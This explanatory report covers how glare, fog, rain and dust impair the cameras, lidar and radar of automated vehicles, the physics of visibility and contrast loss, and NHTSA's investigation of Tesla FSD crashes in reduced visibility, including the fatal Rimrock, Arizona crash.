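# Glare, fog, rain and dust as causes of perception failure in automated driving

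## What automated vehicles need to see, and how weather and light interfere

In automated driving, software controls a car's steering, braking and acceleration for part or all of a trip. The software relies on sensors, which nearly always include cameras. Many vehicles also have radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Low sun, fog, rain and airborne dust reduce what these sensors pick up. A person who drives into fog knows that visibility has dropped, but software has to detect this from its own data. If it gets this wrong, the car can drive on as if the road were clear or stop where a person would have crept forward.

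The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that a human driver must supervise. NHTSA's summary of the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In April 2023, driverless Waymo taxis stopped in San Francisco fog and blocked a street.

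### From sensor to brakes

A car that has broken down in the lane 120 metres ahead appears in a camera image as a small patch of pixels. Perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a picture of the road and the objects on it, has to pick out that patch, label it as a vehicle, and estimate its distance and whether it is moving. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering and brake pressure. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE (2021) that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, similarly divides the driving task into watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and carrying out a response.

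The planner brakes only for objects that the perception system reports. The system may report no object ahead because the road is clear or because the camera is blinded, and the planner receives the same input in both cases unless other software distinguishes them. False detections can also cause harm, because a car that brakes hard for an object that does not exist may be hit from behind.

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. It has the finest resolution of the common sensors, and its images can be used to read signs and identify the colour of traffic lights. It does not measure distance. Depth has to be estimated from geometry, for instance from how large a car appears or how the scene shifts between frames (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

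Lidar supplies its own light. It sends out a pulse and calculates the distance to an object from the time the reflection takes to return. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reflection that returns after one microsecond came from an object 150 metres away. Some units measure a shift in the light's frequency instead. Lidar sweeps its beam across the scene to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which perception software must then sort into road, cars and people.

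Automotive radar typically uses radio waves at 77 to 79 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than that, so they barely disturb the waves. Radar measures speed directly as well as distance, but its image is coarse. Its waves also bounce off surrounding surfaces, and these indirect paths can produce "ghost" targets where there is nothing.

This is why radar is usually ranked above cameras and lidar in bad weather. *ObservDriveBench* (2026) describes camera images that lose contrast, lidar point clouds that become sparse and unstable, and radar that holds up better but gives only rough shapes. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) rates the effect of fog and rain as negligible for radar and moderate to severe for lidar and cameras, based on earlier measurements. The paper's own simulations provide no further evidence that radar is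 robust, because the researchers left the radar data unchanged. They had no validated physical model of how weather degrades it.

### Who has to notice

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how the person and the system divide the work. FSD is a Level 2 driver assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and stay responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be available to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human ready to take over. NHTSA summarizes Level 2 for car buyers as "You Drive, You Monitor" and Level 4 as "When Engaged, System Drives, You Ride". The Waymo cars operate at Level 4, or at least aim for it. *Levels of Automation* (2023), by the city's transport agency, SFMTA, says they "strive for" that level.

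The level of automation determines who must notice when visibility is lost. At Level 2, the driver must. SAE also leaves the driver to decide whether switching the system on is appropriate, and cautions that the system cannot recognise every event on the road. A driver who stops paying attention still holds the driver's role. At Level 4, the system, rather than anyone in the car, must monitor the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, including weather, in which it is supposed to work. When it is about to leave those conditions, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without help.

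In fog, a driver supervising a Level 2 system loses sight of the road at more or less the same time as the cameras. But when sun hits a lens or mud is smeared over it, the driver may see the road perfectly well and have no hint that the system cannot. Only a warning from the system would alert the driver, and SAE's definitions do not require one at Level 2. SAE describes Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not Level 2 systems, as built to monitor and enforce their own limits.

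In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA described the alleged defect as the system's failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it. The agency also asked whether drivers get enough feedback to know when they have exceeded the system's capability. This is consistent with SAE's text, which assigns technical roles but not legal ones. But it suggests that a manufacturer cannot answer a defect inquiry just by pointing out that the driver was supposed to be watching.

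### Measuring visibility

*Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines daytime visibility as the greatest distance at which a person can see and recognise a black object against the horizon sky. The WMO sets this limit at the distance where the object's contrast against the horizon has fallen to 5 percent.

Behind the definition stands a simple law. Air removes light from a beam at a certain rate per metre, the extinction coefficient σ, by scattering and absorption together (in practice mostly scattering). After x metres the fraction of the light that remains is

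e^(−σx)

In 1924 Koschmieder established that the contrast of a distant object against the horizon shrinks by the same factor. Setting the factor to 0.05 and solving for the distance gives the visibility V:

V = ln(20) / σ ≈ 3 / σ

A visibility of 100 metres corresponds to an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre. In that air, a black object 50 metres away keeps about 22 percent of its contrast.

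Contrast falls because droplets between the observer and the object scatter sunlight and skylight into the line of sight. This "airlight" brightens a dark object until it matches the sky behind it. Most of it comes from air quite close to the observer.

The 5 percent threshold is a convention. Koschmieder proposed 2 percent, and others have proposed values from below 1 percent to 20 percent. In air where σ is 0.03, a 2 percent threshold gives a limit of 130 metres and a 20 percent threshold gives 54 metres. Most hazards also don't resemble a black object against the sky. A grey car on grey asphalt starts with less contrast, so it drops below any given threshold at a shorter distance. Because the visibility figure describes only the air, detection range has to be measured separately. Detection range is the greatest distance at which a particular sensor and its software reliably find a given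 object.

The formula linking light loss to visibility assumes that air and lighting are uniform along the whole path. WMO considers the link valid for fog droplets but advises more caution with rain, snow and blowing sand. At night, the distance at which a lamp disappears depends on its strength and on the other lights around it, so a tail light may be visible from well beyond the nominal visibility while an unlit car can't be seen at all.

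*How we measure visibility*, from the UK's Met Office, describes a typical sensor that flashes a xenon lamp into a small volume of air beside it and calculates the extinction coefficient from the scattered light. Applying the result to a road also assumes that the air there is the same, although fog can be very local.

Aviation has agreed visibility limits for haze, mist and fog, but the limits used for motorists vary. Under the aviation reporting rules in WMO (2025), observers report haze only when dry particles reduce visibility to 5,000 metres or less, mist when water droplets reduce it to between 1,000 and 5,000 metres, and fog when droplets reduce it to below 1,000 metres. The aviation limit for fog is much too high for motorists. The Met Office's *Mist, fog, and haze* puts the usual limit for fog in public forecasts at 180 metres and the limit for dense fog at 100 metres, while its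 *How fog affects travel* gives 200 metres as the realistic limit for drivers and 50 metres for dense fog. The table applies Koschmieder's law to these limits.

| Visibility | Extinction coefficient, per metre | Contrast a black object keeps at 100 m | Name for air murkier than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 0.0006 | 94% | Haze or mist |
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 74% | Fog, in aviation |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 22% | Thick fog, for motorists |
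| 100 m | 0.03 | 5% | Dense fog, by one Met Office definition |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.25% | Dense fog, by the other |

Haze and mist reduce contrast only slightly at the distances that matter most to a car. Fog, as aviation defines it, may barely affect the view or block it almost completely, so a weather record that lists only "fog" doesn't show how far ahead objects were visible. At 100 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds.

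### What gets in the way

NHTSA's letter to Tesla defines reduced visibility by its effect on the driving system, not by distance. The term covers circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain may fall outside the definition because wipers can clear it, darkness because the vehicle has headlights, and some glare because the camera can adjust its exposure. The definition also includes conditions that a weather station would not record.

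Fog, dust, smoke and falling rain scatter light in the air, and this is the obstacle that meteorological visibility does capture. Scattering reduces contrast in camera images. It also shortens lidar's range and reduces the number of points it returns. Droplets and dust can cause backscatter too, sending light back to the lidar sensor before the pulse reaches its target, so dense enough fog can appear in the data as an object.

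Even on a clear evening with a visibility of 30 kilometres, glare from a low sun can saturate part of a camera's image sensor. A saturated pixel has reached its maximum value and carries no information about what lies in that direction. Light that scatters inside the lens also degrades neighbouring pixels. A shorter exposure recovers some detail in the bright area but loses detail in the shadows, where a dark car may be. Lidar and radar are largely unaffected because they emit their own signals.

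Raindrops, condensation, mud and ice on a sensor sit in its optical path and can stay there after the weather clears or the car drives out of it. They affect every kind of sensor. Possenti and colleagues cite studies in which water and dust on a radar's cover weakened its signal, so radar's good performance in fog does not mean it will work as well behind a layer of slush. Wipers help only cameras behind the glass they sweep.

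A wet road can interfere with sensors even when the air is clear and the lens is clean. The surface acts partly as a mirror, reflecting headlights and bright sky into the camera, which can hide lane markings. It also deflects laser pulses forward and away from the lidar, so fewer echoes return from the asphalt. Wet or icy roads lengthen the braking distance, so the car needs to detect obstacles earlier, in conditions that make them harder to detect.

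These conditions seldom occur one at a time. When the sun comes out at the end of a shower, there may be drops in the air and on the camera lens, a wet road reflecting light, and a low sun ahead of the car. Possenti and colleagues call such combinations "synergistic" and found no earlier work that had catalogued them systematically. Tests that vary one condition at a time will tend to miss them.

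Weather and glare can cause perception to fail even when every sensor is working. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough. Possenti and colleagues place weather and glare under ISO 21448, although they use the word "fault" for both. The distinction matters because a healthy sensor in thick fog will still pass a self-test that looks for dead pixels or a weak laser.

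### How the system fails

The most obvious perception failure is missing an object. The system may miss a stalled car, for example, because the car's pixels differ too little from the background or because too few lidar points land on it. It then reports the lane as open. The chance of a miss depends on atmospheric conditions, the sensor, the software and the object. Speed strongly affects whether a miss leads to a crash.

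A system may also fail to detect that its perception is degraded. Degradation detection software is meant to catch this, but it must estimate from poor data how much is missing. For example, a motorway in fog and an empty motorway under a flat grey sky can both produce a pale image with no visible objects.

The system may also recognise the problem but respond badly. At Level 2 the response is mostly a warning, which is useful only if the driver has enough time to act on it. At Level 4 the vehicle itself must slow down, pull over or stop. Stopping in a live traffic lane may be safe for the passengers but cause problems for the vehicles behind, including emergency vehicles such as fire engines.

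Perception and degradation detection can fail separately. Perception software sometimes misses a car on a clear day. If a system fails to detect that it has been blinded on an empty road, it hits nothing, and there may be no crash report to reveal the failure. So an investigator who learns that a car under automated control struck another vehicle in fog does not yet know why. The fog may have hidden the vehicle, or it may have been too thin to matter. Even if the fog hid the vehicle, the investigator still has to find out whether the system detected the loss of visibility, and how long before the impact.

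## Establishing whether poor visibility caused a crash: the Tesla investigation

To blame a crash on poor visibility, an investigator has to show that visibility was poor and that the crash would probably not have happened in clear conditions. NHTSA has been examining these questions in crashes involving Tesla's FSD since October 2024. The agency publishes its summaries and its letters to Tesla, so outsiders can follow much of its reasoning, but Tesla can ask it to keep Tesla's replies confidential.

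### The crash near Rimrock

The only death in the case happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 160 kilometres north of Phoenix. Krisher (2024), in the Associated Press story *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, reports the state police account. Just after 5 p.m., a collision between two vehicles blocked the left lane. Two people from a Toyota 4Runner that had stopped were helping to direct traffic when a 2021 Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of them, a 71-year-old woman. She died at the scene. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* identifies her as Johna Story.

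In late November the sun sets near Rimrock at about a quarter past five, so it was only about two degrees above the horizon. A police spokesman told Krisher that the collision happened because the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes, and that this was why police did not charge the driver. Glare had also contributed to the first collision.

Bloomberg later obtained video from the Tesla. According to the car news site Carscoops, direct sunlight on the horizon hides the road ahead, but the video also shows a car slowing in the right lane, other vehicles stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waving at traffic to slow down. The Tesla veered left and then back towards the road before it struck the 4Runner and Story. The driver wrote in a statement for police that cars were stopped ahead and "by the time I saw them, I had no place to go".

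NHTSA dates this crash 28 November, while the Arizona police give 27 November. Time zones probably explain the difference. The news site Electrek matched another fatal Tesla crash to its entry in NHTSA's records and found that Tesla had logged the time in UTC, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona. The Rimrock crash happened just after 5 p.m. on the 27th, which was just after midnight on the 28th in UTC. An investigator who compares a vehicle log with a weather record or the sun's position has to account for the time zone, since a seven-hour error would put the crash in the dark.

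The police finding on glare concerns whether the human driver could see. The police apparently never asked what the car's cameras or software had registered, and Carscoops notes that neither the officers nor the driver mentioned FSD or any other automation in the police report. NHTSA nevertheless counts the crash as one with FSD engaged, based on a report that Tesla filed.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Her lawyer said the case had settled but did not disclose the terms, Transport Topics reported in July 2026. The lawsuit will therefore not produce a court finding on what caused the crash.

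### From four crash reports to an engineering analysis

A 2021 standing order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driving automation to NHTSA. Tesla reported the Rimrock crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened.

The agency opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after finding four such reports. NHTSA wrote that in all four, a Tesla crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. Besides the death at Rimrock, one crash involved a reported injury. The agency estimated that the investigation covered 2,410,002 vehicles, from model years 2016 to 2024.

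In this stage, called a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA mostly sent Tesla questions and reviewed its responses. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed it and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. The upgrade lets investigators expand their testing of existing vehicles and systems, as The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes* explains. An engineering analysis is also the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. The upgrade shows that NHTSA considers the concern serious enough to study further, but it does not establish that the defect exists.

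A recall could well follow, and it could be done through an online software update. Krisher reports that Tesla had already recalled FSD twice under pressure from NHTSA, once because the software rolled through stop signs and once because it broke other traffic laws. Online updates were to fix both problems. NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system, also led to a recall, meant to strengthen the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Within weeks the agency was investigating whether that remedy worked, so a recall over visibility might not resolve the problem either.

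The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It now includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the increase of nearly 800,000 isn't evidence that the problem spread. The number of crashes rose from four to nine, still with one death and one reported injury. NHTSA lists seven of the nine under crash reports or media reports and two under reports from the manufacturer. Only seven of the crashes have public report numbers, including the original four.

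NHTSA is also analysing six recent incidents that it calls "potentially related". These are not among the nine, and adding them to make fifteen would assume that poor visibility and FSD's handling of it played a part in them, which the agency has not yet determined.

### What NHTSA found, and in which crashes

NHTSA's main finding is that, in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired the cameras "and/or" gave no alert about the deterioration until immediately before the crash. Because of the "and/or", readers can't tell how many cars never detected the impairment, how many detected it too late to help, and how many detected it but gave no alert. The difference matters to engineers because better detection won't help if the software already detects the problem but doesn't issue an alert.

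The agency also found that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". This finding applies to "each of these crashes", a phrase that refers to the "additional crashes" in the preceding sentence, which came to light in Tesla's responses. NHTSA repeated both sentences, in the same order, in its closing summary of the preliminary evaluation. It does not say how many additional crashes there were. Some may be among the five added to the count after October 2024, or they may all be outside the nine. The finding therefore can't be extended to Rimrock, where the car hit a parked SUV and a person on foot.

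The lead-vehicle finding links the loss of visibility to the collision. A car with impaired cameras can fail to give an alert and still track the vehicle ahead well enough to brake. For the additional crashes, NHTSA reports that the alert was missing or late and that the software failed to track the vehicle ahead. For the other crashes, it has published only its finding about detection and alerts, so the public evidence linking the impaired cameras to the impact is less complete.

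Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection software the day after it reported the Rimrock crash. Its own analysis indicated that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. This evidence is limited, because "affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all.

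### Crashes missing from the count

Nine crashes is a small number for a fleet of more than three million cars, and it is probably an undercount. A crash has to pass through several steps before NHTSA can count it, and it can drop out at any of them.

The car first has to send its data to Tesla, and Tesla has to recognise a reportable crash in them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened a separate audit of this process after the agency noticed that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they occurred. Tesla must report a crash within one or five days of learning of it, depending on the crash. NHTSA had preliminary information that faulty communication with modules in the cars may have delayed some reports. It also understood that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes had not been doing so, and that Tesla was reviewing older data.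 The audit's list of possibly late reports includes 13781-7181, one of the four that led to the visibility investigation.

Next, Tesla has to establish that FSD was engaged. During the preliminary evaluation, it said that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying and analysing such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Sorting the records is also slow. CBT News reports that, in a parallel investigation of traffic violations by FSD, Tesla told regulators it had to go through thousands of records by hand.

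Someone also has to recognise that visibility was poor, and NHTSA's 2024 definition left a gap here. In its letter that November, NHTSA asked Tesla for crashes in which reduced visibility was present, "including those detected by the subject vehicle and/or allegations made by consumers". If glare blinded the cameras, the software failed to notice, and the driver never complained about visibility, the crash would fall outside both named categories, even though it is the kind of failure under investigation. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA added conditions "identified in post-incident assessments" to the definition. Tesla now has to include crashes in which the poor visibility was discovered only afterwards, for instance when an engineer watched the video.

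Outsiders can do little to find the missing information. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the software version from the public record of one fatal crash at motorway speed, so readers couldn't tell whether Autopilot or FSD had been steering.

For these reasons, nine is better read as a provisional minimum than as a measure of how often such crashes happen. Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility would also require the distance driven with FSD in fog or into a low sun, which is not available. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, split by driving mode, but that would give only the total distance driven with FSD in all conditions.

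### A narrower defect

In its November 2024 letter, NHTSA alleged that FSD failed to detect poor visibility fully or respond to it properly. In its July 2026 letter, it instead alleged that FSD's degradation detection system failed "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately", wording it had already adopted in its March 2026 summaries.

The 2024 version covered the whole driving system. If FSD drove into a dust cloud at full speed and kept going, that alone could count as an inappropriate response, whatever the driver knew. Under the 2026 version, investigators examine one component and its output to the driver. They need to show that the cameras' view was degraded, and that the software either did not detect this or did not warn the driver adequately. A failure to slow down or to see a stopped car is now evidence that the view was degraded, rather than the alleged defect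 itself.

A failure to alert the driver is in some ways easier to prove than a poor response to fog. Alerts leave time-stamped records, whereas judging how a car should have responded to fog requires an agreed standard of good driving in fog. NHTSA also doesn't have to show that a camera-only system could have seen the obstacle, or that different sensors would have.

Other parts of the proof become harder. Investigators need an independent measure of how degraded the view was and when the degradation began, because the system's own record is in dispute. They also have to decide what counts as an appropriate warning. The March 2026 summary uses the phrase "with sufficient time to respond" for alerting the driver, but NHTSA has not published a figure in seconds. In July it asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise each kind of obscured view, how long after that it alerts the driver,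 and how long the driver then has before the system disengages.

The change also affects what a recall might achieve. When the case opened, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a nonprofit, told Krisher that earlier investigations had been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". He saw the new case as a test of whether the system could detect hazards at all, whether or not the driver was attentive. The 2026 definition puts some of the onus back on the driver. Tesla might be able to meet it by giving earlier and clearer warnings, without improving what the cameras can detect. Those warnings would help only drivers who can take over in time.

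NHTSA also shortened the period in which FSD must have been active. In 2024 a crash qualified if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. In 2026 the limit was 15 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 460 metres. The shorter period still includes crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel, or the system handed back control, shortly before impact. Counting only crashes with FSD engaged at impact would exclude these, although a late handover is one of the failures NHTSA is looking for.

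### The evidence for a single crash

NHTSA has asked Tesla for a standard set of data on every crash that meets the definition. The table lists the main items and what an investigator can expect to learn from them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the car's cameras | How glare, fog or dust affected the view, and when the obstacle first became visible | Whether the software picked out the obstacle |
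| Recreation of the driver's display, and of the path the software planned | Which road users the software had found, and where it intended to go | Why it missed the others |
| Alerts about degraded visibility, by type | Whether the system registered the problem, and whether it told the driver | Whether the driver noticed |
| Time between the last alert and the crash | The longest time that the driver had to react to that alert | Whether an earlier alert was possible |
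| FSD and firmware versions | Which detection and warning software was running | How well that version worked |
| Event data recorder | Typically speed, pedal use and braking in the last seconds | What the cameras or the driver could see |
| Logs from the CAN bus, the network that links the car's electronic units | Commands and driver inputs, in order | The reasons for a command |
| Speed at impact | With the earlier speed, whether the car slowed before it hit | Whether the person or the system braked |
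| Police report and complaints | Weather, sun, road layout and witness accounts | Often, whether automation was on |

Several of these are useful only in combination. If the video shows a stopped car 100 metres ahead and the recreated display shows an empty lane, the perception system failed to detect the car. If the display shows the car but the planned path runs through it, the fault lies in planning, and the glare may not have contributed to the crash.

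NHTSA asks Tesla to divide the alerts into visual alerts, visual alerts with a sound, and "non-driver facing" alerts, which exist only inside the system. An internal alert alone would show that the software detected the problem but did not warn the driver. If there was no alert of any kind and the view was in fact degraded, the software failed to detect the problem.

If a car is travelling at 110 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry asphalt, the car covers 46 metres before the brakes act and another 67 metres while it slows. At its original speed, it would cover those 113 metres in about 3.7 seconds. An alert 10 seconds before impact therefore gives an attentive driver time to stop, but an alert one second before impact comes when the obstacle is 31 metres away, and the car hits it before the driver can brake. A driver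 who has looked away needs longer than 1.5 seconds to react. A driver who can't see the obstacle has to treat the alert itself as the reason to brake.

Vehicle data can also contradict what people say. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software (FSD) was on. According to Fortune (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed. The crash had nothing to do with visibility, but it shows why investigators need to establish more than whether FSD was on. If someone overrides FSD in fog and then crashes, a database might record the crash as an FSD crash in poor visibility even though neither the cameras nor the warnings caused it.

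People who watch a recording of a crash know where the obstacle is and can replay the clip, so they will find cues, such as the waving bystander at Rimrock, that a driver or program with a second or two to act might have missed. The recording may also have been processed differently from the image data the perception software received.

### Other explanations

Perhaps no driver could have coped with the glare at Rimrock. The police account supports this, and so does the first collision, in which glare played a part before the Tesla arrived. This evidence makes it more likely that the sun contributed to the crash, and less likely that the driver would have done much better without FSD, at least at the same speed. Carscoops also questions whether a warning would have helped, since it's unclear how the driver could have seen what was coming even if the system had handed back control in time.

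The driver didn't need to see Story to slow down. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law site, argues that a driver or automated system that can't see must slow down enough to avoid whatever may be ahead. According to the post, the state's crash record faults the Tesla driver for "speed too fast for conditions". That doesn't conflict with the decision not to charge the driver, because a contributing factor in a crash record is not a criminal finding. But the question becomes why the car was going so fast towards a stretch of road that nobody could see, rather than whether the obstacle was visible. With FSD engaged, the software was controlling the speed, but the driver remained responsible for it.

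Even if the driver could see no better than the cameras, that would not answer the defect NHTSA now alleges. A driver squinting into the sun may not know that the cameras are also impaired, and he may trust the car more when he cannot see well himself. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency infers this possibility from the reported circumstances and has published no driver interviews that would confirm it.

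Inattention is harder to rule out. The Rimrock driver said he saw the stopped cars too late, which is as consistent with looking elsewhere as with being dazzled by the sun. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an Atlantic article about a personal accident with FSD, Krikorian (2026) argues that near-perfect performance makes drivers less vigilant. If so, using the system predictably leads to some inattention, and blaming inattention doesn't rule out the system as a cause. Records from the driver monitoring system, which checks whether the driver is attentive, would help to determine the role of inattention. If clear alerts came ten seconds before impact and the driver ignored them, inattention explains most of the crash. If no alert came, the driver may still have been careless, but NHTSA's alleged defect would be present too.

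FSD might also have missed the 4Runner on a clear afternoon. Driver assistance systems are known to have trouble with stopped vehicles in the road. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation began with 11 reports of Teslas that struck parked emergency vehicles, and it eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, in which 14 people died. Those crashes involved a less sophisticated system than FSD, but they show that a Tesla hitting a stopped car in glare does not prove that the glare caused the crash.

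Investigators can test whether poor visibility caused a crash by comparing how far away FSD detects objects in clear and poor conditions. In July NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear, well-lit conditions, and for the same figures in fog, smoke and direct sunlight. If FSD detected a parked SUV at 150 metres in clear conditions but at only 40 metres in glare, the 110-metre reduction would be strong evidence that glare caused a miss. If the two distances were similar, the investigator would have to look for another cause. General figures might not apply to a particular crash, so it would be better to run the crash video through the software version used in the crash, along with images of the same road without the sun in them.

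The public evidence strongly suggests that low sun contributed to the Rimrock crash. The police account, the video, the earlier collision and the time of day largely agree. The claim that FSD failed to recognise the glare or to warn in time rests on NHTSA's general finding about the crashes it reviewed, because neither the agency nor Tesla has published the alert record for this one. Too little is public about the alerts, the car's speed and the driver's actions to tell whether a timely warning would have saved Story.

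### The requests still open

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests. Besides the crash data, mileage and detection distances, NHTSA asks how the visibility software classifies a view as degraded and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", a camera technique that Tesla calls direct photon counting, and public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, on what FSD can do.

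In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla to state, for each relevant software change, whether it intends to file a safety recall and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. The agency asked the same question in its letter of November 2024, at the start of the case, so the request does not show that it has made up its mind. According to Transport Topics, Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues, so Tesla's answer may have to cover hardware as well as software.

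Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. A late or incomplete answer could cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September and left the other sixteen due in August. Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material, giving much the same reason for each of the eight.

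The postponed answers include the evidence for each crash, Tesla's tests and analyses, its software changes, and the alerts drivers receive. These records could show whether the warnings failed and whether better ones would have mattered. The August memo appears to be the latest filing NHTSA had made public in the case by early December 2026. There was no public sign by then that the agency had closed the investigation or that Tesla had agreed to a recall.

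## Estimating what cameras lose in glare, fog, dust and rain

NHTSA has asked Tesla how far away FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, but no answer is public. Outsiders can estimate part of the answer by using physics to calculate how much of an object's contrast reaches the camera. Tests on published detectors then give a rough idea of how well software can detect objects with the remaining contrast.

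### Contrast in fog

In fog, airlight gradually replaces an object's own light as the distance grows. If the object has brightness J up close and the fog at the horizon has brightness A, a camera at distance d receives

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here β is the extinction coefficient, the σ of the visibility formula; camera researchers mostly write β. The horizon has brightness A, so it differs from the object by A − I = (A − J)·t. Dividing by A gives the contrast:

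C(d) = C0·e^(−βd)

C0 is the contrast up close. This is the law behind the visibility formula, V = 3.0/β.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated three fogs. The densest had a visibility of 50 metres, which corresponds to an extinction coefficient (β) of 0.06 per metre. In that fog, an object keeps about 22 percent of its contrast at 25 metres, 5 percent at 50 metres and 0.25 percent at 100 metres. Contrast halves about every 12 metres, so a camera system that needs half as much contrast as another can see only about 12 metres further.

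The law applies to an object seen against the horizon, so it overestimates the contrast between a person and the road behind them. Suppose the person has a brightness of 2,000 units and the road 3,000, a contrast of 33 percent in clear air. In the 50-metre fog, at a distance of 25 metres, the difference of 1,000 units shrinks to 223. Airlight also brightens both. If the fog's own brightness is 10,000 units, the road appears at about 8,440 and the person at 8,215, a contrast of 2.6 percent. Applying the law directly, by multiplying 33 percent by 0.22, would have given 7 percent.

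### Glare

Each pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it during the exposure. When it can hold no more charge, it is saturated. A shorter exposure avoids saturation but loses detail in the shadows. How much detail a camera can keep in both bright and dark areas depends on the sensor's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and faintest light it can record at once. Engineers give this ratio in decibels, as 20·log10(brightest/faintest), so 60 dB means 1,000 to 1 and 120 dB means a million to 1.

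A 60 dB camera whose pixels fill at 30,000 units can record light as faint as 30 units. That range easily includes a person at 2,000 units and the road at 3,000, but a patch of sky near the sun, at 3 million units, saturates the pixels. If the camera cuts its exposure a hundredfold to capture the sky, the faintest light it can record rises to 3,000 units, and the person can't be distinguished from noise. A 120 dB sensor could record both the person and the sky. Sensors often reach such ranges by combining long and short exposures, which can blur or double objects that move between them.

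A wide dynamic range does not remove stray light. Some sunlight scatters off the glass surfaces inside the lens, and off dirt, scratches and greasy film on the windscreen, and spreads across the sensor as a veil. If this veil adds 20,000 units everywhere, the signal from the person rises from 2,000 to 22,000 and the signal from the road from 3,000 to 23,000. The difference is still 1,000 units, but the contrast drops from 33 percent to about 4 percent. Unlike fog, the veil reduces contrast by the same proportion whether the person is 10 or 100 metres away.

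*Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) documents this loss of contrast across whole images, along with shifts in colour, in two experimental lens designs rather than car cameras. According to *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025), a study of a fixed camera that watches trucks reverse into a dock, light from just outside or near the field of view is often the most likely to cause glare. Glare is therefore possible even when the sun is logged as outside the frame.

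### Drops, dirt, spray and dust

A raindrop on the lens, or on the windscreen in front of it, acts as a small, badly focused lens. It bends light from elsewhere into one patch of the image and blurs the edges there. A drop a few millimetres wide can hide a whole person because it sits so close to the camera.

Rain on the lens can reduce detection much more than rain in the air. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a small test in December rain. Software detected a pedestrian 100 percent of the time with no rain and a clear lens, 8.3 percent with rain on the lens, and 41.6 percent with a jet of air blowing across the lens. The jet did not affect the rain between the camera and the pedestrian, so the improvement presumably came from the cleaner lens. The rates cover ten-second intervals in one experiment, which is too little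 data to predict how another camera would perform.

Even where wipers sweep the glass, the blade crosses the camera's view, and a worn blade leaves streaks. The thin film of water or grease in these streaks spreads light from a low sun or oncoming headlights into long bright bands. Mud and dried salt block light and also scatter it, so a dirty lens that gives a usable picture under cloud may fail when the car turns towards the sun.

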